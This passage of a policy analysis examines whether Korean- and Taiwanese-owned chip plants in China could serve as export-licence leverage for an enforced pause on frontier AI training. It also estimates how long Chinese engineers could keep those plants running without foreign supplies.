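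The offers made for the licences are better evidence. SK Hynix drafted several versions of its applications and offered to build factories in the United States. The extra equipment spending that Wang reports at both companies' Chinese NAND plants would be partly wasted without American machines. Beijing has made no known offer. On this evidence, the two Korean companies want the licences more than the Chinese government does, so a threat to withhold them would work better on Seoul than on Beijing.

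This means withholding licences would hurt the coalition. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is putting commercial burdens on the same companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The harm would differ between plants. TSMC could lose Nanjing without much harm, but Beijing would not miss the plant much either, because Chinese foundries can make many 28 nm chips themselves. Losing Wuxi's DRAM would hurt both Beijing and SK Hynix far more. The coalition would therefore have the most leverage at the plants whose closure would harm it most.

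In principle, the coalition could restore supplies quickly, since BIS can issue a licence whenever it wants. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to restore any permissions they had withdrawn for machines made in their countries. It is much less certain that Beijing would believe a promise to restore supplies.

### The New York factory

Only one bargain over the licences is publicly known in any detail, and China was not a party to it. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, wanted to fill Mod B, the largely empty second building at Dalian.

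Meanwhile, the Trump administration was pressing foreign chipmakers to expand in the United States or face tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 billion NAND factory plan in upstate New York* (2026). Solidigm proposed to build two NAND plants in Marcy, near Utica, New York, for about US$45 billion, which might eventually have grown to US$100 billion. In return, it wanted American machines for Mod B. The company argued that higher output at Dalian would help pay for the American plants and keep it competitive until they opened.

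In mid-October 2026, The Standard carried the first report that Solidigm had made the American factory conditional on the licence. Two weeks later, *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that made the same connection. Solidigm never confirmed the condition, but it is fairly well established because two news agencies reported it from their own sources.

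In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS. One person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about the investment and eager to work things out. Over the next two months, Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times and refined the applications with them.

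Then the talks stalled. In late October Kessler held to the August 2025 policy, but the department did not formally refuse the licence. As long as the department gave no answer, the company had a reason to keep its American offer open, and Kessler did not have to make an exception.

The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, which limit American money going into Chinese technology, and it told the company it would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said nothing would go forward "without a green light from the White House". The growth limit attached to SK Hynix's CHIPS Act grant may also have been a problem, because filling Mod B would have raised Dalian's output by about half.

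SK Hynix was also finding it harder to raise money. On 23 October it suspended a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, citing market conditions, after South Korean authorities raised concerns about its existing shareholders. In November NAND prices fell across all product lines, ending a rally of about a year. TrendForce forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027 because Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The extra chips from Mod B would then have earned less than the company had expected in August.

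Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, and ended its option to lease the site, according to Boursorama's *SK Hynix abandonne son projet d'usine de puces électroniques*, a French version of a Reuters report. The news became public the next day. Washington had still not granted the licences for Mod B.

People involved disagree about why the project failed. A spokesperson for New York governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration, saying it "could not clear a path to support this investment". Anthony Picente, who runs the county where the plants would have stood, believes the company could not get the whole project together in time, according to WAMC's *Solidigm won’t build chip plant Near Utica* (2026). He also pointed to a federal tax credit for chip factories that expires at the end of December. One Reuters source cited both the slowing NAND market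 and the stalled talks. Solidigm has not given its reasons and says it is still considering sites around the world.

The project probably could not go ahead without the licence, but the lack of one was probably not the only reason it failed. Solidigm had tied the project to the licence from the start, and the talks had stalled before NAND prices fell in November. By December, though, a licence might not have saved the project. The argument that Dalian had to pay for New York was probably in part a negotiating position, since SK Hynix had record earnings. Nam notes, however, that the company also needs a great deal of money for investment in Korea.

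The episode offers mixed support for the bargaining-chip view. Washington passed up an offer of US$45 billion rather than let more machines go to Dalian, so it can credibly threaten to withhold a licence. A promise to grant one looks much less credible, since at least three parts of the government had to agree and Lutnick's apparent enthusiasm in August did not produce a licence in three months. A Chinese negotiator offered the same licences would have to ask whether the official making the offer could deliver them.

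Kessler may not have been bargaining. As far as the reports show, he never said what he wanted in return for the licence, and he repeated a policy that left no room for a trade. Washington also had less to lose than the headline figure implies, because SK Hynix has started building a packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana and is in talks to lease part of Intel's planned factory in Ohio. SK Hynix tried hardest to make a trade, and it used its own investment as the bargaining chip.

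### Chips for rare earths

China has shown how effective export licences can be as leverage. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for several of them. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but China was slow to issue the licences, and American manufacturers began to shut down for lack of supplies. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Beijing was using the bureaucratic slowdown to bring the Americans back to negotiations.

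It worked within a month. On 9 June Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the United States was willing to lift some chip export controls if China approved rare earth exports (Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls*, 2025). He excluded advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China (The Asia Business Daily's *As China Blocks Rare Earth Exports, U.S. Signals Easing of Semiconductor Controls*). The two sides agreed on a new framework in London two days later.

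Rare earths meet the conditions for a lever much better than the plants do. American factories need the metals within weeks. China loses little by delaying shipments, because the sales are small compared with the damage a shortage does abroad, and it can resume shipments by approving forms. The plants would work more slowly as a lever, and much of the damage would fall on the coalition's own firms.

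The clearest evidence that anyone in the US government has thought of the plants as leverage over Beijing dates from June 2025. Days after the London talks, reports emerged that Washington might revoke the three companies' permissions. A White House official told Reuters that the United States was "just laying the groundwork" in case the truce collapsed and did not intend to use the tactic at that time (The Jakarta Post (2025)).

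Kessler, by contrast, presented the plan as part of a crackdown on critical American technology going to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop. White House officials told the newspaper that the plan was not an escalation and would make licensing for chip equipment resemble China's system for rare earths.

Later events fit Kessler's explanation better. BIS announced the end of the Korean plants' VEU status in August 2025, while the truce was still in force. Washington would have had no reason to do so then if it had been saving the measure in case the truce collapsed. Rhodium Group, a research firm, distinguishes "foundational" chip controls, which serve to contain China, from "transactional" ones, which a government can trade away. It classed the planned move against the plants as fitting containment. It also said the administration was pursuing both policies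 without much coordination, which may be why officials gave such different explanations.

Trump and Xi reached a broader truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls it had announced that month and to issue general licences covering rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) adds that China would end its retaliation against American chipmakers. Washington in turn agreed to a one-year suspension of a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it.

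South China Morning Post's *Trump-Xi deal* reports that Beijing agreed to let the foreign chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments from its plant in China. The deal's published terms did not cover the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants. BIS granted those plants their first annual licences two months later, and neither government presented the licences as part of the truce.

The two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a US$30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The plants do not appear among the announced results.

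A Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times describes a tacit understanding behind the truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and critical minerals would flow from China to the United States. Existing restrictions, including the annual licences, stayed in place. American officials complained that Chinese magnets were not arriving in the agreed volumes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released its new rule on remote access to AI chips. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics said Washington was presenting the rule as closing loopholes, and that the truce could depend on whether Beijing accepted the distinction between that and a new restriction.

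The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute. China said the two sides would draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had already used in May. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis, reported that the Chinese account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, and that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that Beijing should instead hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls and keep negotiating, because it needs to stop further American restrictions (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

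Xi also told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders talked about AI safety in the same week that their governments argued about chips, but neither publicly offered a concession on one in return for a concession on the other. A bargain over an AI pause would need to link the two. The governments may have discussed such a link in private, but the trades they have announced exchange one commercial restriction for another.

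### Weaknesses of the lever

Washington can trade a concession only once. If the Commerce Department had let Solidigm fill Mod B in return for the New York plants, the machines would have been in Dalian for good, and the coalition could not have offered them to Beijing later in return for a halt to frontier training. The objection is weaker for parts and service, because a full Mod B would have needed them every year and the coalition would have had more to withhold afterwards.

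Using one licence for several purposes also makes it unclear what China must do to get it. Suppose China stopped frontier training, but Washington withheld SK Hynix's licence because of a dispute over tariffs or an American factory. Beijing would have complied and received nothing. For the licences to work as leverage, the coalition would have to tie them only to the pause and say so publicly. Washington did the opposite in 2026, when it let the licence for Mod B become part of a negotiation about jobs in New York.

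American policy has also changed direction so often that Beijing would give little weight to any promise. Washington changed the plants' permissions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and its policy on AI chips has changed more sharply. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It is unclear how many of them reached China. In November the department tightened the rules, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a US$150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips.

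These figures are public only because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release licensing records that are normally confidential. A quiet reward for Beijing could become public the same way. Critics in Congress would attack it, and the next Commerce official might withdraw it.

Washington's reversals weaken its promises more than its threats. After November 2026, Beijing can't doubt that Washington will tighten controls, even days before a summit. But if Beijing expects new restrictions whatever it does, it gains little by complying and has more reason to replace American technology. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to free itself from dependence on the United States within two to three years. China's promises are also less credible because it was slow to issue rare-earth licences after Geneva.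 The two governments have kept making deals anyway, which suggests that each still sees some value in the other's promises, at least when it can check compliance within months, but a pause would have to last much longer.

Chinese memory makers are also reducing the value of what the coalition could withhold. YMTC became the world's third-largest NAND supplier in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by The Standard. Counterpoint also estimates that CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to that quarter, as reported in Global Times' *China's chip rise reshapes ties with South Korea amid competition and interdependence*. Counterpoint thinks CXMT could grow from about 320,000 wafers a month to 420,000 in 2027. That increase would equal more than half the wafers SK Hynix can start each month in Wuxi, although a CXMT wafer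 does not necessarily hold as much memory.

The plants will probably lose their bargaining value at different speeds. If TrendForce is right about a NAND surplus in 2027, Beijing would have less reason to worry about Xi'an and Dalian that year. Goldman Sachs expects the DRAM shortage to last through 2027 and ease in 2028, partly because of CXMT's expansion, so Wuxi would keep its value for at least another year. These forecasts assume that Chinese companies can keep buying foreign equipment, which the coalition would prevent in an enforced pause.

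## Whether China could run the plants without foreign supplies

If the coalition stopped supplying the four plants, or Beijing took them over, how long they could keep running would depend on what the coalition cut off and how quickly Chinese firms could replace it. If Chinese engineers could keep Xi'an at full output for years, the plant would be a serious leak and the annual licence would give the coalition little leverage. If its lines stopped within weeks, Beijing would gain little by seizing it.

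### Three depths of cut-off

The mildest cut-off is an equipment ban, under which the coalition sells no new machines but still supplies parts and repairs for the old ones. A service ban also stops spare parts, materials and visits from the toolmakers' engineers. In a break with the parent company, the plant also loses its owner's recipes, software and staff, and gets no more masks, the glass plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer of a chip.

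An equipment ban would hardly affect output at first. Well-kept chipmaking machines can run for ten or twenty years, so a plant could keep making the same chips while its rivals moved to newer ones. BIS's stated policy against upgrades and expansion at the plants is a milder form of such a ban.

A service ban would affect the plants much sooner, because a fab uses up some of its supplies very quickly. The table gives rough, typical ranges, since the companies do not publish each plant's stock levels.

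| Supply | How long it typically lasts | Chinese substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gases and cleaning chemicals | Days to weeks | Chinese firms make most common ones |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive lacquer | Months, because it spoils in storage | Available for older processes; the finest grades come mainly from Japan |
| Chamber parts, such as the rings that surround a wafer during etching | Weeks to months of use | Available for many machines |
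| Lasers, pumps and wafer holders | One to several years | Available for some machines |
| Whole machines | Ten to twenty years | Depends on the type of machine |

An owner that feared a cut-off could stockpile spare parts, but it could not build up several years' worth of photoresist.

A shortage of one type of machine can stop a whole line, because every wafer has to pass through every type, usually many times. A fab with a hundred working etching machines cannot make chips if it has no working lithography machine. Without inspection tools, engineers cannot tell which of several hundred steps has gone wrong, and the yield falls. Fortune (2025) reported that China had no domestic alternative to KLA's measurement (metrology) and inspection tools. David Chuang of Isaiah Research told the magazine that Chinese foundries "will do anything to acquire metrology tools".

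After a break with the parent company, the machines would keep running at first, because they already hold the recipes for current products and local staff run them every day. Trouble would start when a serious fault occurred that the plant's own engineers could not trace, or when a customer wanted a new design. Wuxi is the likely exception. If SK Hynix does send its wafers to Korea for the EUV steps, the plant would lose most of its output as soon as those shipments stopped.

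Chinese chipmakers have already lived through cut-offs of different severity, and three cases show how each company coped.

### Fujian Jinhua

Only Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM maker, lost its equipment, its suppliers' support and its technology partner almost at once. In 2018 it was finishing a US$5.65 billion fab and had begun trial production, according to the South China Morning Post. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that it was months away from a deadline for full-scale production of some 60,000 wafers a month. Its DRAM process came from United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that had sent about 300 engineers to the site.

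American prosecutors accused Jinhua of stealing technology. The US Department of Commerce put the company on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, from 30 October 2018 (*Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List*, 2018). American and European suppliers left.

Accounts differ on how fast production stopped. Four weeks after the ban, SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) relayed reports that the line had shut down completely. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a Financial Times report that production would halt by March 2019, when imported materials ran out. Perhaps most of the line stopped at once and a small part kept running on existing stocks. If the March date is right, Jinhua's materials would have lasted four or five months in trial production, which uses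 far less than full-volume production.

More than 200 of the UMC engineers had gone home by early 2019. Their departure left Jinhua without essential experience of ramping up and running DRAM production, according to BusinessDay. Jinhua then looked for a foreign chipmaker that would provide technology and expertise in return for the use of its site (KrASIA, *Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua reportedly seeks foreign 'white knight'*). In late 2022, four years after the ban, the DRAM project had not recovered, but Huawei engineers were reportedly helping Jinhua restart as a maker of logic chips for Huawei (Lu, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*).

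Jinhua exaggerates how fragile a mature plant would be, because it had never made DRAM in volume. Wuxi has done so for twenty years.

### YMTC

YMTC lost much of its American support in late 2022, when Washington restricted its most advanced production in October and put it on the Entity List in December. KLA and Lam Research had to stop selling to YMTC and servicing its machines, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC making progress*. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that YMTC could not get tools it had already paid for. Two years earlier, a YMTC vice-president had told the Taipei Times that over 80% of its equipment came from the United States and Japan.

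YMTC had a net loss of 19.2 billion yuan on revenue of 18.7 billion in 2023, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO*. Export controls were only part of the cause, because memory prices also slumped worldwide that year. 3DTested dates the start of YMTC's slowdown to the second half of 2023 and quotes an assessment that it could "no longer expand their fabs".

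That verdict proved wrong within two years. YMTC made a profit in 2024. Its capacity grew from an expected 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, to around 200,000 in April 2026, according to Evertiq's *YMTC plans new fabs to boost capacity amid rising US-China tensions* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 14% of the world's NAND, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). The memory boom explains much of the profit but not the growth in capacity.

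Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* reports, citing YMTC's listing documents, that the company's fabs ran at 98% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026. Few of its machines were therefore probably idle for lack of parts three years after the American engineers left, unless YMTC excludes broken machines from its stated capacity.

Chinese suppliers made this possible. Besides AMEC's etching machines, YMTC bought etching and deposition tools from Naura Technology and deposition tools from Piotech. Naura, China's largest chip-equipment maker, also made electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing, to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service (Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025)). This is the most direct evidence that Chinese firms can keep a foreign machine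 running after its maker stops servicing it, but it covers only one of the hundreds of parts in an etching machine.

NAND also suits Chinese tools unusually well because its hardest steps are etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest (Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*). Even so, YMTC at one point had to reduce its layer count because of poor yields on Chinese machines (Notebookcheck's *YMTC builds homegrown NAND production line to sidestep U.S. sanctions*).

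YMTC never faced a coalition of countries cutting off its supplies. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply and service many of its machines, and in November 2026 it still relied on foreign suppliers for lithography, inspection and some other advanced tools, according to Reuters' *China's top flash memory chipmaker targets more homegrown tools for new factory*. It took one to two years to recover with Dutch and Japanese help, and how it would have done without that help is unknown.

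### SMIC

The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. The restriction mainly targeted equipment for SMIC's most advanced chips, and the company kept buying much of what it needed for older ones. From October 2022, US rules also barred American engineers from supporting SMIC's advanced lines.

SMIC's output did not collapse after the listing, and its technology advanced. In August 2023, less than three years later, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made. SMIC made it with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation of lithography before EUV, which print through a thin film of water. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that SMIC's 7 nm lines widely use scanners from ASML and Nikon, and that China has no equivalent it can use for volume production.

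A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese fabs such as SMIC used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave local firms a chance, until the controls left them no choice. By the end of 2025, Naura's etching tools were running on a 14 nm process, and SMIC was testing them on its 7 nm line.

ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced Chinese fabs, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on their American competitors. Some of China's apparent resilience therefore comes from Dutch and Japanese supply, which an enforced pause would end.

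### What a seized plant would lack

YMTC and SMIC also had the advantage of running their own processes, which a seized plant in Xi'an or Wuxi would not. When YMTC replaced a Lam machine with one from AMEC, its engineers knew what the step was supposed to achieve and could redesign the recipe around the new tool. Many of the people who could do this for Samsung's Xi'an plant are based in Korea. The local staff know how to run Samsung's process, and some could probably adapt parts of it, but each new machine would bring problems that the parent company used to solve.

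Beijing could instead hand the plant to a Chinese company with its own process, much as Huawei reportedly took an interest in Jinhua's idle site. This would work best where the Chinese process resembles the plant's old one.

Samsung's Xi'an site is the obvious candidate to be taken over by a Chinese company, with YMTC as the new operator. But YMTC makes the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them together, so it would need bonding machines and a different mix of other tools. Even with Korean engineers on site and American licences, Samsung expects to take more than a year to convert most of one Xi'an fab to its own next generation of memory. YMTC would probably need longer, though reusing the buildings, cleanrooms and many of the etching machines would save it time.

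Dalian would be harder to convert, since almost nobody else uses its floating-gate design. At Wuxi, CXMT could bring in a DRAM process that does not need EUV, but the plant would have to give up the 1a process, which accounts for nearly all its current output. SMIC already makes chips of the kind TSMC makes in Nanjing, so that plant might be the easiest to take over, but China might also gain the least from it. Nexperia's Chinese plant kept running without its parent company, but it packages chips, which is far simpler than making them.

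### How far Chinese tools reach in 2026

The types of tool that Chinese suppliers can provide matter more than their total market share. Chinese fabs now buy about 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to an estimate Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Deutsche Bank puts the Chinese share of a US$28 billion market near 40%, excluding lithography and measurement tools (Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026)).

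| Step | Chinese position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About 50% self-sufficient (end of 2025); Chinese firms supply most of YMTC's cleaning and polishing tools (November 2026) | Reuters, Reuters |
| Etching | Naura tools in use for NAND with more than 300 layers and for 14 nm logic; on test at 7 nm | Reuters |
| Deposition | At or near the level that advanced chips need, but Chinese firms could not replace every foreign machine quickly | ChinaTalk |
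| Inspection | YMTC still depends partly on foreign tools (November 2026) | Reuters |
| Lithography | One 28 nm-class scanner, barely used in production; another on test at SMIC since late 2025 and years from volume use | Tom's Hardware |

A country that makes 40% of its chipmaking equipment by value cannot run 40% of its fabs alone, because every modern line needs lithography machines. If it makes none fit for volume production, it cannot build even one modern line without foreign help.

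State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, according to Reuters. The average order was about 2 million yuan (roughly US$290,000), while a modern immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler equipment. Chinese firms may therefore be better at keeping old lithography machines running than at building new ones, and a plant cut off from foreign supplies would need maintenance first.

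Beijing is pushing chipmakers to buy more Chinese equipment. Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that companies seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines where Chinese tools are not yet fully available. One source said the eventual aim is 100%.

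YMTC's third fab in Wuhan meets the requirement, with just over half its equipment from Chinese suppliers. The company expects to start building a fourth in 2027, and wants at least 60% of that fab's equipment to be Chinese and hopes for 70%. The foreign equipment would still include the lithography machines. The requirement does little for the four plants, because it covers new capacity and their machines are already in place. Reuters does not say whether it applies to foreign owners. If it does, SK Hynix would have needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's for the tools in its second Dalian building.

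### Could Chinese engineers keep foreign machines running?

Congress may soon test whether China could run the plants without foreign supplies. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would bar sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China, including the Korean-owned plants. It would also end servicing at the fabs of SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington imposed its own on their companies.

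*Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 negotiators were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence act before 20 December. The Dutch government is trying to block the bill. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese plants hold 343 of ASML's immersion machines.

Those who expect a service ban to work argue that chipmaking machines need constant attention. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein say the MATCH bill would make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's Greek report *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

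ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of the service engineers in China are Chinese, hired locally by the toolmakers or their subcontractors, so if ASML left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. A few specialised repairs do need experts from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

Getting parts would be harder than finding staff. A DUV machine prints with light from an excimer laser, which wears out and is usually replaced with one from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copies of many other parts. The machine would still print with a slightly less stable laser, but more of the chips would be faulty.

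A ban might also remove a reason for Chinese restraint. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that critics of the bill warn China could take apart, modify and copy the machines once maintenance stopped. Under an enforced pause, the legal and commercial reasons not to do so would mostly be gone.

The experts' one-year limit looks too short for etching, deposition and cleaning machines, where YMTC and Naura have already replaced some American support. It is more plausible for lithography and inspection, where Chinese firms have always had Dutch, Japanese and some American help.

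### An illustration

A simple calculation shows why small differences in these judgements matter so much. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any of the four plants.

In a simple model, a production line has four critical groups of machines: lithography, etching, deposition and inspection. At the start, each group has just enough machines for full output. After a service ban, each group keeps all its machines running until its stock of parts runs out, then loses a fixed percentage of its remaining machines each month. Every wafer needs all four groups, so the group with the least capacity limits the line's output.

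If the stock lasts s months and the monthly loss rate is r, the group's output after t months (for t > s) is (1 − r)^(t − s) of the original. It falls to half after s + ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r) months. The table shows the result for the weakest group.

| Machines lost each month | No stock of parts | Six months' stock | Twelve months' stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 40 months | 46 months |
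| 3% | 23 months | 29 months | 35 months |
| 5% | 14 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 10% | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Repair skill can keep a plant running longer than its stock of parts alone would. If Chinese workshops learned to make enough parts to cut the loss rate from 5% to 2.5% a month, the line would fall to half output after 27 months instead of 14, even with no stock. A company like Naura helps lower the loss rate when it makes a replacement chuck.

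The weakest group of machines also limits how much stockpiling helps. Suppose etching loses 5% of its machines a month and lithography 3%, and the owner has a year's parts for etching but none for lithography. Etching would be down to half its machines after 26 months, but lithography would get there after 23, so the last three months' worth of etching parts would add nothing.

The prediction that every advanced tool would fail within a year implies a much steeper decline than any row in the table. For 95% of a group of machines to fail in twelve months, about 22% of those still running would have to fail each month. That could happen if a single part with no substitute, such as a laser, wore out in every machine at about the same time. Ordinary wear would be slower, and engineers could keep some machines running with parts from dead ones, which the calculation does not include.

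It also leaves out photoresist and assumes that each step has a large group of machines. If a plant ran out of the right photoresist after six months, it would stop then, however many machines still worked. Where a step depends on only two machines, the first failure halves output at once.

A plant that had six months of spare parts and then lost 3% to 5% of its remaining output each month would fall to half output in 20 to 29 months. This seems a reasonable guess for Xi'an under a service ban, if Chinese substitutes exist for its resists, but a poor one for Wuxi, which reportedly sends wafers to Korea for processing. Ending those shipments would cut Wuxi's output that far within weeks. If Xi'an broke with Samsung, its yields would fall as well as its number of working machines, so its output of good chips would probably halve before its wafer output did.

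### Evidence that would settle it

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have the most useful facts. Their maintenance and inventory records show how often each type of machine fails, which parts it uses up, and how many months of parts and materials each plant keeps. Any coalition that included South Korea and Taiwan could ask for these figures before deciding on a cut-off. Shipping records between Wuxi and SK Hynix's Korean fabs would show whether unfinished wafers are actually shipped between them.

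Evidence on whether Chinese tools could replace foreign ones would have to come from China. YMTC planned to start a trial line using only Chinese tools in the second half of 2025. The line's yield, and the number of wafers it can process without a foreign scanner, would show how far a plant could get without coalition equipment. If AMEC's etching machines passed qualification at one of the Korean-owned plants, that would show that Chinese tools can run a foreign company's recipes, which YMTC's line can't test.

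The MATCH Act would provide the best test of a service ban. If it passed and the Dutch and Japanese governments complied, SMIC and YMTC would have to keep hundreds of foreign machines running by themselves. A year of their wafer output would give a measured loss rate to replace the assumed ones above. That rate would understate the losses at a seized plant, because both companies would still have the engineers who designed their processes.

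## How much AI computing the plants' output could support

Even if the four plants kept running through an enforced pause and China could use everything they made, their chips would matter to the pause only by letting Chinese developers train larger models than they otherwise could. None of the plants makes AI processors today, so their effect depends on how much computing China already has and which parts it is short of.

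### China's supply of AI computing

Analysts count AI computing in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a processor that went on sale in 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure was roughly a third of all China's AI computing, which implies a total of about two million H100e.

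Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100e that year. Epoch AI breaks Huawei's output down by the memory each chip uses. The H100e figures below are calculated from the chips' published speeds, except the 910C's, which is what remains of Huawei's total.

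| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Ordinary low-power DRAM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Foreign HBM therefore supports over two-fifths of Huawei's computing output this year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Without the stockpile or smuggling, Huawei would produce about 500,000 H100e a year at this year's rates.

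China also gets computing from abroad. Before the US rules of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times. An enforced pause would aim to end both. If it succeeded, Chinese developers would have the processors already in the country, which would keep working for years, and whatever domestic firms could still make.

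China's domestic chips perform worse in practice than their peak speed suggests. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, which may improve as more Chinese developers use it.

### Storage from Xi'an and Dalian

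A training run reads its data from storage and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which it can restart after a fault. The data and checkpoints need less storage than the size of these projects suggests.

A large training project might, for example, use fifty trillion words or word fragments of text, which fill 200 terabytes at four bytes each. A checkpoint of a model with two trillion parameters needs about 24 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter. If the developer saved one every hour for 100 days and kept them all, the checkpoints would fill about 58,000 terabytes. A wafer of 200-layer NAND holds very roughly 80 terabytes, so the project would need about 730 wafers. The Xi'an plant can start 100,000 a month and would make that many in five or six hours. Training on video could need ten times as much storage, or a little over two days' output.

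Storage can also slow training because thousands of processors saving their work at once may have to wait for the drives. Engineers deal with this by spreading the data over more drives and using faster networks, and a few thousand extra drives are a small purchase for a project of this size.

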